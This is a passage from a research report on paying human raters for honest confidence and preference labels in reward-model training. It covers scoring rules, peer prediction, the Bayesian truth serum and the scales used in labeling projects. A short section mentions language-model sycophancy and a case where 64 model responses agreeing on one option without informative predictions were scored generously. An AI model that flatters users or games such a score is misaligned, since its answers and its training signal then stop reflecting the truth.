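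For labels with two options, the threshold has to be above one half. With a threshold T of 0.8, five known-answer items and a maximum bonus of one dollar, the starting sum is 0.8⁵ dollars, or 33 cents. Each right answer multiplies it by 1.25, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a rater believes her answer is right with probability p, answering multiplies her expected bonus by 1.25p and skipping leaves it unchanged, so she should answer when p is above 0.8. Someone who answers all five at random can expect 3 cents.

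Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only payment that gives raters the right incentive and satisfies "no free lunch", their condition that a rater who gets every attempted known-answer item wrong receives the minimum payment. They also prove that no other payment with the right incentive pays less to people who answer at random. In experiments with over 900 worker-task pairs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, error rates fell significantly at the same or lower cost. They describe the improvement as often twofold or more.

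The comparison changed both the payment and the option to skip, so part of the improvement may come from workers answering fewer hard items. Skipping is useful when sorting photographs of bridges, since another worker can label whatever the first one skipped. In preference data, the skipped items would often be the close comparisons, where a confidence rating matters most.

Losing the whole bonus after one mistake also makes cautious people skip too many questions. With the square-root utility used earlier, answering multiplies expected utility by p/√T, so the rater answers only if p is above √T. An intended threshold of 0.80 therefore becomes 0.89. If the project instead multiplied the bonus by 1/T² for each correct answer, this rater would use the intended threshold, but a risk-neutral one would answer at anything above 0.64.

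Shah and Zhou extend the payment to several confidence levels, again by multiplying together a score for each item. For example, "moderately sure" could multiply the bonus by 1.33 if the answer is right and by 0.5 if it is wrong, while "absolutely sure" could multiply it by 1.39 or zero. A rater who wants the highest average payment skips an item when their confidence is below 60 percent, chooses "moderately sure" between 60 and 90, and chooses "absolutely sure" above 90. Each verbal level therefore corresponds to a range of probabilities, which ordinary verbal scales don't specify.

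### A flat fee and a request for honesty

The cheapest method is to ask for an honest number and pay the same whatever the answer. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared this with BDM and the binarized rule among 470 Mechanical Turk workers. The flat-fee group earned 20 cents for each part of the study and read, "You should report your beliefs as accurately as possible." The other groups could win 40 cents per part. They read how the payment worked and that accuracy gave them the best chance of winning, but saw no table of their chances.

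Participants first judged chance events such as dice rolls, where the right answer is known. The table shows these results and measures of effort.

| | Flat fee | BDM | Binarized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right on chance events | 59.5% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Average error, in percentage points | 11.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Payment quiz, right at first attempt | 72% | 47% | 73% |
| Difficulty of instructions, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
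| Minutes for the whole study | 11.7 | 14.7 | 15.1 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. Skill with numbers mattered far more than the payment. Under the flat fee, attentive, numerate participants with a college degree gave exactly the right answer about 87 percent of the time, compared with about 45 percent for otherwise similar people with low numeracy. The bonuses seemed to help people without a degree, but not enough to raise the overall average. The quiz scores are only roughly comparable between groups because each group answered questions about its own payment method.

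The bonuses had a clearer effect when no answer was obvious. Participants rated how likely four factual statements were to be true, such as whether West Virginia had belonged to the Confederacy. Compared with the flat fee, the binarized rule lowered the share of answers at exactly 50 percent by 8.5 percentage points and raised the share on the correct side of 50 by 8.8 points. When participants judged whether another person had answered correctly, the binarized rule lowered the share of 50 percent answers by 14 points, and BDM lowered it by 8. Burdea and Woon suggest that people paid a flat fee sometimes answer 50 to avoid thinking.

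Schlag and Tremewan, by contrast, found many more answers of 50 under BDM, but they compared it with a simpler paid method, while Burdea and Woon compared it with no incentive. An answer of 50 can come from laziness, confusion or deliberate hedging, and each payment method affects these differently. Burdea and Woon also didn't show raters the payoff numbers that had increased answers of 50 in Pittsburgh. Their results suggest that the binarized rule can reduce lazy answers if raters don't see the payoffs, but they don't establish that showing them is harmless.

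Most of the extra time comes before the rating starts. Reading about the payment and taking the quiz took about a minute and a half longer with a bonus than with the flat fee, while a report about a factual statement took between 7 and 9 seconds in every group. The difference would hardly matter in a project where people read the instructions once and then rate hundreds of items.

Burdea and Woon had found no overall difference, but in a later online comparison, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran and colleagues found larger errors under the binarized rule, and to a lesser extent under BDM, than without a bonus. Under BDM, people who were good with numbers made smaller errors, and those who found the method difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate. Neither numerical skill nor extra effort helped under the binarized rule. The two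 studies share two researchers and use similar methods, so their disagreement is a reason not to expect a large gain in accuracy from either bonus.

Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *A Horse Race among Truth Serums*, compared unpaid reports with five paid methods in a two-player game. They found no differences among the paid methods. Unpaid reports predicted other players' behavior as well as paid reports did, but paid reports better predicted what the participants themselves did. A bonus may therefore bring reports closer to the beliefs people act on without making those beliefs more accurate. For a reward model, accuracy about the label matters more, and unpaid reports were as accurate as paid ones in this game.

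Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) similarly conclude in their literature survey, *Experimental methods*, that unpaid reports seem to do as well as complex paid methods. They conjecture that simple payments, such as a prize for an exact guess, would do better than either, but they found very few studies that made the comparison. Flat-fee experiments are also short. Participants in Burdea and Woon's study spent about 14 minutes on it, so it provides little evidence of how carefully raters answer confidence questions after hundreds of them in a week.

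A bonus can also change how people find their answers. Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2022), in *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, paid respondents in a representative online survey for accurate answers about economic facts. The bonus made no difference to beliefs about average earnings in different professions, but it made beliefs about public school spending more accurate. Many respondents gave the same few figures, which suggested that they had looked them up. Encouraging people to use a search engine, without a bonus, produced very similar results.

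For factual labels, project managers may want raters to look up answers. This becomes a problem when the answers to the known-answer items are online and the answers to ordinary items are not. Raters will then appear well informed on the items used to check them, and managers will trust their confidence too much on the ordinary items. Burdea and Woon displayed their factual statements as pictures so that participants couldn't paste the text into a search engine.

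### Why contests and cutoffs reward exaggeration

Projects may prefer to give a bonus only to the best raters, or to those whose score passes a cutoff. This breaks the incentive for honesty, even if a proper scoring rule produces the scores, because raters then benefit only from qualifying for the bonus, not from raising their average score.

Suppose a rater is 80 percent sure of each of ten independent labels, and the project pays a bonus if her average quadratic score is at least 0.91. If she honestly reports 80 percent every time, a right label scores 0.96 and a wrong one 0.36. One wrong label lowers her average to 0.90, so she needs all ten to be right, which happens 10.7 percent of the time. If she reports 90 percent, a right label scores 0.99 and a wrong one 0.19, so she averages 0.91 with one wrong label and still gets the bonus. Exaggerating raises her chance of the bonus to 37.6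 percent, even though it lowers her expected score.

An easy cutoff has the opposite effect. At 0.75, she can guarantee the bonus by reporting 50 for every item, while honest reports earn it 88 percent of the time.

A contest can cause the same problem without a fixed cutoff. If ten raters who are each 80 percent sure of the same label compete for one prize and all report 80, they tie, and each has a 10 percent chance of winning. If one rater reports 90 instead, she wins outright whenever the label is right, which gives her an 80 percent chance. If the other nine report 100, she does better by reporting slightly less than 100, since she then wins alone in the 20 percent of cases where the label is wrong. Her best report therefore depends on what the other raters report.

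A project can still offer a single large prize by lottery. Each of the ten raters gets a chance of winning equal to one tenth of their average quadratic score. If these chances add up to less than 100 percent, there may be no winner. Each rater's chance rises in proportion to their own score, so honest reporting again gives them the best chance of winning.

### When the bonus changes the label

A confidence bonus can also give the rater a reason to choose a worse label than the one she believes in, a possibility this section has not yet considered. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, describe a person who is unsure of the right answer to a multiple-choice question but certain that one option is wrong. The person can collect the full confidence bonus by choosing that option and reporting zero confidence in it.

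A rater might assign probabilities of 40, 30, 30 and 0 percent to an item's four possible labels. She can earn 50 cents for a correct label and up to a dollar for her confidence report under the quadratic rule. If she picks the likeliest label and honestly reports 40 percent, she can expect 20 cents for accuracy and 76 cents for confidence. If she picks the label she considers impossible and honestly reports 0 percent, she can expect a full dollar for confidence. She therefore expects to earn four cents more by choosing a label she believes is wrong, even though her confidence report is still honest.

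The accuracy bonus is too small here. Under the quadratic rule, a risk-neutral rater prefers a label with probability p to one with a lower probability p' if the accuracy bonus is larger than (1 - p - p') times the maximum confidence bonus. An accuracy bonus as large as the maximum confidence bonus is always enough. With only two labels, p and p' add up to one, so any accuracy bonus above zero is enough. With no accuracy bonus, the rater earns the same for "A, 80 percent" as for "B, 20 percent".

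A price list avoids the problem without an accuracy bonus. If an honest rater has confidence p in the label she chose, her chance of winning the prize is (1 + p²)/2, which always rises with p. In the example, choosing the most likely label gives her a 58 percent chance, and choosing the impossible one gives her 50 percent. Pęski and Stewart cite an experiment by Coffman (2014) that used BDM this way for each question on a multiple-choice test, and they confirm that it did not distort the answers.

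For some questions, no payment works. Suppose a project pays raters for each correct label and asks how likely they are to get at least 80 out of 100 right. A rater can deliberately fail and report a zero percent chance. Pęski and Stewart prove that no bonus for this question both makes honest reports strictly best and preserves the incentive to label well for every possible belief. When raters are paid by the number of correct answers, the question has to ask about a quantity that corresponds to a weighted sum of the results on individual items. The expected number of correct labels qualifies, as does the expected improvement from the first half to the second. The chance of passing a cutoff does not, because how much any one label matters depends on how many of the others are right.

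Questions about rank have the same weakness. In Niederle and Vesterlund's 2007 competition experiment, participants earned a bonus for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four. Pęski and Stewart point out that someone with little hope of winning the tournament could do badly on purpose and guess last place.

Raters can also exploit the frequency method by mislabeling on purpose. If each of 20 items has an obviously wrong option, a rater can choose all of them, guess that none are right and be sure of the prize. An honest rater who believes each label has a 0.80 chance of being correct wins it only 22 percent of the time. To offset this advantage, the project would have to pay at least 5 percent of the prize for each correct label. It could instead wait until the labels are in before revealing that it will ask how many are correct, but Pęski and Stewart doubt that this works when people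 face the same task repeatedly, as raters do.

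## Paying for honesty when a preference has no correct answer

A scoring rule needs an event that somebody can check, and "answer A is better" isn't one if the two answers differ only in matters of taste. A project can still ask for the probability of something observable, such as another rater's choice, and use a scoring rule to pay for that. Giving raters a reason to report their own preferences honestly is harder, and the methods for doing so use other raters' answers in place of a correct answer.

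### Choosing the event

Suppose a rater compares two birthday poems written by a chatbot, one rhymed and one in free verse. She is certain that she prefers the free verse, but she expects only 60 percent of raters to share her taste. Her honest confidence depends on the event:

| Event | Honest report |
|---|---|
| She makes the same choice next week | 99% |
| A randomly chosen second rater agrees with her | 60% |
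| Most of 11 other raters agree with her | 75% |
| Most of 101 other raters agree with her | 98% |
| A poetry editor agrees with her | Depends on the editor's taste |

The majority figures follow from the binomial formula. A larger group is more likely to have a majority on her side, even though the share of people who agree with her stays at 60 percent. If the reward model should represent the whole population, the natural event to ask her about is therefore the second rater's choice. A report of 60 percent gives a target margin of 0.41, while a report of 98 percent gives 3.9, which would imply that hardly anyone likes rhymes.

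Scoring a rater's confidence against whether an expert agrees with her works well when the answers differ in accuracy, but on a question of taste, the expert's agreement measures the expert's taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* argues that checking preference annotators against experts works poorly because annotators differ from one another, and proposes checking whether they agree with themselves instead. This can expose careless raters, but it is a poor basis for paying for confidence because raters control the outcome. A rater can report 100 percent confidence and then match her earlier choice by remembering it or by always picking the longer answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give a similar example of an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate and so ensure that the outcome matches her negative rating.

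Instead of hiring a second rater for every item, the project can draw one item in 20 at random for a second opinion and pay for confidence ratings only on those items. The scoring rule stays proper, but the project has to pay 20 times as much per checked item to keep the same average incentive.

The wording of the question also matters, because it can reward a rater for lying about her preference. Suppose the project uses a price list and asks for the chance that another rater "will agree with you". A rater who prefers the rhymed poem and expects 40 percent of raters to agree has a 58 percent chance of the prize if she is honest. If she claims to prefer the free verse and reports 60 percent, her chance rises to 68 percent. The project can avoid this by asking for the chance that another rater prefers the free verse. Her own choice then doesn't affect her pay, so she has no financial reason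 to lie about it or to think about it carefully.

### Why paying for agreement fails minority raters

The simplest way to pay for the choice is to give raters a bonus when they match each other, which economists call output agreement. Von Ahn and Dabbish introduced it in 2004 in a computer game where two players earned points for giving the same label to an image. Its weakness is that it can reward raters for guessing what others will say instead of reporting what they believe. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 such methods, illustrates this with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the species does better by typing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't recognize the species.

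The same thing happens with preferences. Suppose that raters compare a new model's answers with an old model's. In half of the pairs, 85 percent of raters prefer the new answer, and in the other half only 45 percent do. (The numbers come from Miller and colleagues' example, which was about product reviews.) Raters know these figures but can't tell which group a pair belongs to. Someone who prefers the old answer should conclude that there is a 79 percent chance that the pair is from the second group. She then expects

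0.79 × 45 percent + 0.21 × 85 percent = 54 percent

of other raters to prefer the new answer. With a one-dollar bonus for matching a second rater, she can expect 46 cents if she is honest and 54 cents if she claims to prefer the new answer. If everyone in her position does this, the data will show a unanimous preference for the new model.

### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues designed peer prediction to remove this pressure. The rater states only her preference, and the project works out what that preference implies about other people:

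1. The rater reports which answer she prefers.
2. The project calculates how likely a person with that preference should think it is that another rater prefers the new answer. In the example, this is 71 percent for someone who prefers the new answer and 54 percent for someone who prefers the old one.
3. The project looks up another rater's choice and scores the calculated probability against it with a proper scoring rule.

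Under the quadratic rule, the payments in dollars are:

| Her report | The other rater prefers the new answer | The other rater prefers the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Old | 0.78 | 0.71 |

A rater who prefers the old answer and thinks there is a 54 percent chance that the other rater disagrees can expect 75 cents for reporting "old" and 72 for "new". She earns more by being honest even though she expects to be in the minority. She doesn't need to do the calculation herself, but she has to trust the project to do it correctly.

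The project can do so only if it knows what raters believe before they read the answers and how their own preference changes that belief. Under the quadratic rule, a rater does best by choosing the report whose calculated probability is closest to their actual belief. The midpoint between 54 and 71 is about 62 percent, so a rater who prefers the old answer but thinks that 65 percent of others prefer the new one earns more by reporting "new". Minority raters with unusual beliefs about the majority still have a reason to hide their preference.

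Honesty is also only one of several equilibria, meaning patterns of behavior in which no rater can earn more by changing only their own behavior. In the best-paid equilibrium, every rater always reports "new", so the data contain no information. Each rater then earns 92 cents per item, compared with an average of 78 cents when everyone is honest. A rater who reports "old" while the others report "new" earns 78 cents.

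Later methods remove this reward by using several items. Correlated agreement, for example, pays raters when their answers to the same item match and deducts when their answers to different items match. In the example, two honest raters agree 62.5 percent of the time on the same pair and 54.5 percent of the time on two unrelated pairs, so their average score is 0.08. If both always report "new", all their answers match, across pairs as well as on the same pair, and the score is zero.

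Zhang, Pennock and colleagues show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) that a bonus cutoff can undo these guarantees. One method they compare, the peer truth serum, pays for each match in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. In the example, matching on "new" pays 1/0.65 = 1.54 points and matching on "old" pays 1/0.35 = 2.86. Honest raters average 1.18 points per item, and a rater who always reports "old" averages 1.00. But suppose the project pays a bonus only for scoring above 2 on one randomly drawn item, which requires a match on "old". The honest rater then has a 16 percent chance of the bonus, and the rater who always reports "old" has a 35 percent chance. Zhang and colleagues fix this by turning each score into a chance of winning a fixed amount, as the binarized rule does. The extra randomness makes it harder to tell careful raters from careless ones, so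 they also propose splitting a batch into parts and running a separate lottery for each.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, doesn't require the project to know what raters believe beforehand. Each rater answers two questions: which answer do you prefer, and what share of raters will choose each answer? In Healy's notation, slightly adapted, a rater who chose answer k receives

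log(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ x_j log(p_j / x_j).

Here x_j is the share of raters who chose answer j, y_j is the geometric average of the shares that raters predicted for it, and p_j is this rater's own prediction. The weight α sets how much predictions count. The first part rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. The second part penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero only if the rater predicts the shares exactly.

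The first part favors honesty because a person's own preference is evidence about other people's. Those who prefer the old answer predict that 46 percent will choose it, while those who prefer the new answer predict that 29 percent will choose the old one. So each group expects others to underestimate the popularity of the answer it prefers.

With a large number of honest raters, the scores for the choice depend on the pair:

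| Pair | Score for "old" | Score for "new" |
|---|---|---|
| 45 percent prefer the new answer | 0.38 | -0.30 |
| 85 percent prefer the new answer | -0.73 | 0.22 |

A rater who prefers the old answer thinks there is a 79 percent chance that the pair belongs in the top row. Her expected score is 0.15 if she reports "old" and -0.19 if she reports "new".

The second question, which asks for predicted shares, may be more useful to a labeling project than the first. A predicted share is close to a rating of how confident someone is that a random rater would choose a given answer, and the project can use it as a soft label. The rule bases payment for the prediction on how it compares with the actual shares, so it can pay for confidence and preferences at the same time.

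The method needs many raters per item, though later versions work with as few as two or three. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) lists two conditions, both identified by Prelec, that shrink the advantage of honest answers toward zero. First, people already know how popular each answer is, so they learn nothing more about this from their own preference. Second, people give the same answer for different reasons. Both conditions are likely in preference data. Raters who have seen many answers from the same two models know roughly how often each wins, and one person may prefer an answer for its tone while another prefers it for its accuracy.

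### Scoring against an estimate of the truth

Proxy scoring keeps the ordinary scoring rule but replaces the missing outcome with an estimate t between 0 and 1, such as the average of other raters' reports. Under the quadratic rule, a report q then earns

1 - t(1 - t) - (q - t)².

This is the earlier formula for the average payment with the estimate in place of the rater's belief, so her best report is whatever she expects the estimate to be. If five other raters report 60, 70, 70, 80 and 80 percent, the estimate is 72 percent. A rater who believes 80 percent but expects this average earns 79.8 cents for reporting 72 and 79.2 cents for reporting 80. The payment rewards honesty only if she thinks the group's average is as good an estimate as her own, or at least no more likely to be too low than too high. A rater who has noticed something the others missed earns more by leaving it out of her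 report.

If the event is a random rater's preference, the project can avoid this by using other raters' votes instead of their confidence ratings. When three of five honest raters choose A, the estimate is 0.6. Any one vote share may be far from the population's, but vote shares are right on average, so a rater who thinks 80 percent of people prefer A should report 80.

Surrogate scoring handles a stand-in that is wrong in a known way. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, assume that a correct label exists but that the project sees only another rater's noisy version of it. Let e₁ be the chance that this second rater misses a true event and e₀ the chance that they report one that isn't there. If S1 and S0 are the usual payments when the event is true and false, the project pays

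- [(1 - e₀)S1 - e₁S0] / (1 - e₁ - e₀) if the second rater reports that the event is true
- [(1 - e₁)S0 - e₀S1] / (1 - e₁ - e₀) if the second rater reports that it is false.

In the medicine example, if the second rater is wrong 20 percent of the time whichever answer is right, someone who is 80 percent sure that answer A is factually right should expect the second rater to confirm it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. An ordinary scoring rule would therefore lead her to report 68. Under the corrected rule, a report of 80 earns 1.16 dollars if the second rater confirms A and 0.16 dollars if not. When A is right, the average payment is 0.8 × 1.16 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.96 dollars, which is what the quadratic rule would have paid if the correct answer were known. When A is wrong, the average is 0.36 dollars, which also matches the quadratic rule, so reporting 80 is again best.

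The correction makes payments more variable. The gap between the two outcomes grows from 60 cents to a dollar, and a report of 100 percent can cost the rater 33 cents. The gap is even wider when the second raters are less reliable. A cautious rater therefore has more reason to hedge than under the ordinary quadratic rule, unless the project pools the payments over many items.

The project can estimate the error rates without an answer key. Liu and Chen send each item to three raters and count how often one, two and all three of them report that the event is true. These three frequencies determine e₁, e₀ and the share of true events, provided that the raters' errors are independent and the project knows whether more than half of the events are true. If everyone always gives the same answer, the estimates of e₁ and e₀ add up to 1, so the project can recognize this and pay nothing.

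Surrogate scoring suits the factual part of a comparison better than taste. The birthday poems have no correct label, so a second rater can't be wrong about them. A project could treat the majority's preference as correct, but then the "error rate" is the size of the minority, which may be 5 percent for one pair and 45 percent for the next, whereas Liu and Chen assume that each rater's error rates stay the same across items. Even if the correction worked, it would produce the probability that most people prefer A, which overstates the margin for close pairs.

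### Comparisons between AI answers

Most methods that use several items also assume that the items are interchangeable. Comparisons aren't, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment on this pattern and names RLHF as one use. Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The project finds a third answer, C, and looks up how a second rater compared C with B and how a third compared C with A. If the first rater's preference is informative, A is probably good and B is probably weak, so C should beat B more often than it beats A. The first rater gains 2 points if C beat B and lost to A, loses 2 if C lost to B and beat A, and gets nothing otherwise.

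Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays them more. Raters don't have to state a probability, but the project may need up to six times as many comparisons to complete the triangles.

To test the payment, Chen and colleagues took a fairly uniform group of 249 women, aged 30 to 49 and from the same parts of Japan, and calculated what they would have earned from their rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75 percent would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about half for random answers. Tests with more varied groups also favored honest answers. But the researchers warn that the method may fail when preferences are polarized. A rater who likes innovative phones may earn more by misreporting if she is paired with two raters who want cheap and simple ones. AI preference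 data contain similar divisions, for example over how cautious medical answers should be.

Nobody was paid in this test, so it can't show how raters would respond to the payment. Lehmann objects to all such recalculations for this reason, since payments are meant to change what people report. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports an experiment that did pay preference annotators. The bonus depended on known-answer items, which the researchers chose because a reward model assigned the preference a probability above 99.99 percent. Such items can catch inattentive raters but provide no incentive specific to close comparisons.

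Other recent work applies these payments to language models instead of people. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction scores to evaluate and train models. It calls the assumption of shared prior beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use and proves that a large and varied pool of participants can make the assumption unnecessary. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward to counter models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training a model on a score removes the need to explain the formula, but uninformative agreement is still a danger. The sycophancy paper describes a group of 64 responses that all chose the same option, though their predictions had not converged on it. The group received a generous score instead of zero.

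### What people do under these payments

Lehmann concludes that the evidence from human experiments is too limited and weak to recommend any of these methods for practical use yet. He blames the methods' complexity, because a payment rule can't influence people as intended if they don't understand it.

The clearest warning comes from Gao and colleagues, who tested peer prediction on Mechanical Turk in 2014. In each of many rounds, participants received one of two signals and were asked to report it. They could see what each combination of reports would pay, and they soon coordinated on uninformative reports that paid more than truthful ones. A control group that received fixed pay reported more truthfully. The experiment favored fixed pay because coordination was easy and honesty took no effort. Labeling takes more effort, but raters who work on the same project for months have time to learn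 which answers pay.

Paying for honesty has better results when people have to work for their information. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked participants to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the correct one. Participants could first draw marbles from the correct box, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. One group made peer bets, in which the payment depended on other people's answers. The researchers explained the payments fully but didn't hint that honesty was best. The peer-bet group did more extra tasks than people on a flat fee, though fewer than people paid for the correct answer. Doing extra tasks made guesses more accurate. But in a second study, peer bets lowered participants' reported understanding of the task. A very similar method, the Bayesian market, made no difference to truthfulness in a separate study.

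Simple agreement payments have also done better than the theory suggests. In *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013) found that people reviewed texts more accurately when their pay depended on pairwise comparisons with other reviewers than when they had no incentive to be honest. They also cite an experiment by Huang and Fu in which people answered more accurately when told their reward depended on similarity to their peers' answers rather than to expert answers. If most people's best guess about others is their own opinion, an agreement bonus mainly encourages care. It can still penalize honest answers from raters who know their taste is unusual.

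The best evidence for proxy scoring comes from forecasting. Karger and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,284 people on Prolific for ten forecasting tasks. One group received no accuracy bonus, another earned more for matching the actual outcomes, and a third earned more for predicting a highly skilled team's forecasts. The third group was significantly more accurate than the group without a bonus and slightly, but not significantly, less accurate than the group paid for matching outcomes. Proxy scoring rewards honest answers when people think the proxy knows better than they do, as these participants probably did. A project could copy this design for factual questions by scoring raters against a specialist panel.

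### Telling raters that honesty pays

Prelec suggested assuring people that truthful answers earn the most, without explaining the Bayesian truth serum to them. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and points out that most studies that claim to test the serum really test the assurance. He concludes that the assurance reliably makes reports more accurate.

In experiments by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people marked which names and terms they recognized from a list that included invented ones. Paying them a small amount for each item they marked led them to claim more of the invented ones, but adding the assurance removed almost all of this exaggeration. In another of their experiments, people making real donations gave 44 percent of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77 percent without the assurance and 47 percent with it. The assurance had a weaker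 effect in a study by Barrage and Lee (2010), where 40 percent voted for a donation when the vote was real. When the vote was hypothetical, 81 percent did so without the assurance and 66 percent with it.

These people had a reason to give a false answer, such as money or wanting to look generous. Confidence ratings more often go wrong because raters hedge or don't think hard. Results are mixed in studies where people had no obvious reason to lie. Baillon and colleagues (2022) found that the assurance, backed by serum payments, made no difference to answers about health, well-being and language skills. It did make people slightly less likely to accept an answer that the researchers had selected in advance, which suggests they took somewhat more care. In an experiment closer to labeling, Shaw and colleagues (2011) had people judge the quality of content, and the assurance led to more accurate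 judgments than a proper scoring rule did.

Whether the assurance is true depends on the payment method. Participants in the Pittsburgh group that saw no payoff numbers read that accurate reports gave them the best chance of the prize. This was true for anyone who combines the two chances as the theory assumes, whatever other participants did. Under the Bayesian truth serum or peer prediction, such an assurance is true only if the other raters are honest and have the beliefs that the method assumes. Nobody can promise that in advance, so Lehmann considers the claim potentially untrue and therefore deceptive.

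He gives examples where the assumptions probably failed. In a study of long-term energy prices, experts who predicted that oil would rise by 11 to 25 percent, or by 51 percent or more, received high scores, but those who predicted 26 to 50 percent received a negative one. An expert who honestly expected a rise in the middle range would have scored higher by choosing either of the other two. In another study, researchers told psychologists that the serum rewarded truthful answers about their questionable research practices, but also asked them how many of their colleagues would refuse to admit what they had done. The researchers therefore expected some dishonesty, which removes the serum's guarantee.

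The assurance also works, at least for a while, if the project has no such payment rule, but giving it then is deceptive. It is also risky with raters who work for months, see their pay and can talk to each other, because a rater who discovers one false statement about bonuses has reason to doubt the project's other statements.

A project that uses peer prediction can make a weaker but more accurate statement, such as "If other raters answer honestly, we expect honest answers to earn you the most." It can make the stronger promise for confidence alone, if it asks each rater for the chance that another rater will choose A and scores her prediction against that rater's recorded choice. An accurate prediction then has the highest expected score whether or not the other rater was honest. The promise doesn't cover her own choice between A and B.

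## How labeling projects ask for confidence and how raters are paid

In the experiments described so far, people gave a probability. Labeling projects that publish their methods more often ask raters which of two answers is better and by how much. Neither question is about how likely the rater is to be right, though the responses are easy to misread that way.

### From a plain choice to a six-step scale

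The simplest format requires raters to choose one of two answers, even if they can't tell them apart. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) used this format on Mechanical Turk to evaluate a model, taking the majority vote of three workers on each pair.

Some projects also let raters choose a tie. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) says this is uncommon in human preference datasets, because a tie seems to convey nothing useful about the two answers. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge", and the instructions allowed ties between equivalent answers.

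Other projects ask raters how strong their preference is. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, raters chose an answer and then said whether it was "significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/ unsure". The scale in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has "marginally better" as its lowest step and drops "unsure", the only word that referred to doubt.

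The chipmaker NVIDIA used a six-step scale on which raters chose response 1 or response 2 as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". It left out ties to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*), but raters could reject both responses as invalid. NVIDIA kept the scale for a later dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, labeled by over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*).

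Five-step scales put a tie in the middle. *Command A* (2025), a report on an enterprise language model, describes a scale with "much better" and "slightly better" on each side of "Tie". The developers used it to compare models and found that merging the strong and weak preferences didn't change the models' ranking, but they kept the separate steps because these helped annotators feel confident in their ratings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the same scale, with "about the same" in place of "Tie", for people judging answers to their own past questions to ChatGPT.

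Continuous scales, which suit a slider, are common where raters score one item at a time. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle. A score of 50 could mean the rater sees moderate harm, or that they can't decide between no harm and severe harm.

The formats differ most in what they offer a rater who has no clear favorite:

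| Scale | The answers seem equally good | The rater can't tell which is better |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | "negligibly better/ unsure" | "negligibly better/ unsure" |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | "slightly better" for the shorter answer | Skip the task |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | "about the same" | No separate option |
| *Selective Context Preference Optimization* | "Tie" | "Both bad / cannot judge" |

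*TasteRoute* (2026), a project on choosing between video generators, most clearly separates having no preference from being unable to judge. Annotators choose A, B, "no preference" or "cannot judge", and those who choose A or B then rate their preference as slight, moderate or strong. But the reasons offered for "cannot judge" are a playback problem, two unacceptable videos, no meaningful difference and an unclear prompt. None of these fits an annotator who sees a meaningful difference but doesn't know which video is better.

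### Being sure that A is slightly better

These verbal steps all measure strength of preference, though on some scales the lowest step also covers doubt. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA told raters to choose "slightly better" when the answers are equally correct and the difference is "minor or a matter of personal preference", and "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't.

In the two cases from the start of this report, a rater compares two copies of a text, one of which has a single spelling mistake, and two answers that give contradictory drug doses. The rater is 99 percent sure that the copy without the mistake is better, and 60 percent sure that answer A has the right dose.

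| Pair | Strength under the instructions | Confidence | Margin that fits the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spelling mistake | Slightly better | 99% | 4.60 |
| Contradictory doses | Much better, if A is right | 60% | 0.41 |

If a project treats "slightly better" as 75 percent confidence and "much better" as 95 percent, it trains the reward model toward margins of 1.10 and 2.94. This reverses the order of the rater's confidence, because the larger margin goes to the pair where the rater was close to guessing. The opposite mistake is to treat confidence as strength of preference, which would make a spelling error look like a worse fault than a wrong dose. A reward model has only one margin per pair, so the project has to decide whether it should represent confidence or strength of preference.

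The dose question also has no good answer on the six-step scale. If "much better" counts as 3 points for A or -3 for B, the probability-weighted average is 0.6 × 3 - 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. The nearest step is "slightly better", but the instructions reserve it for answers that are equally correct, so the rater can't express the doubt without breaking them.

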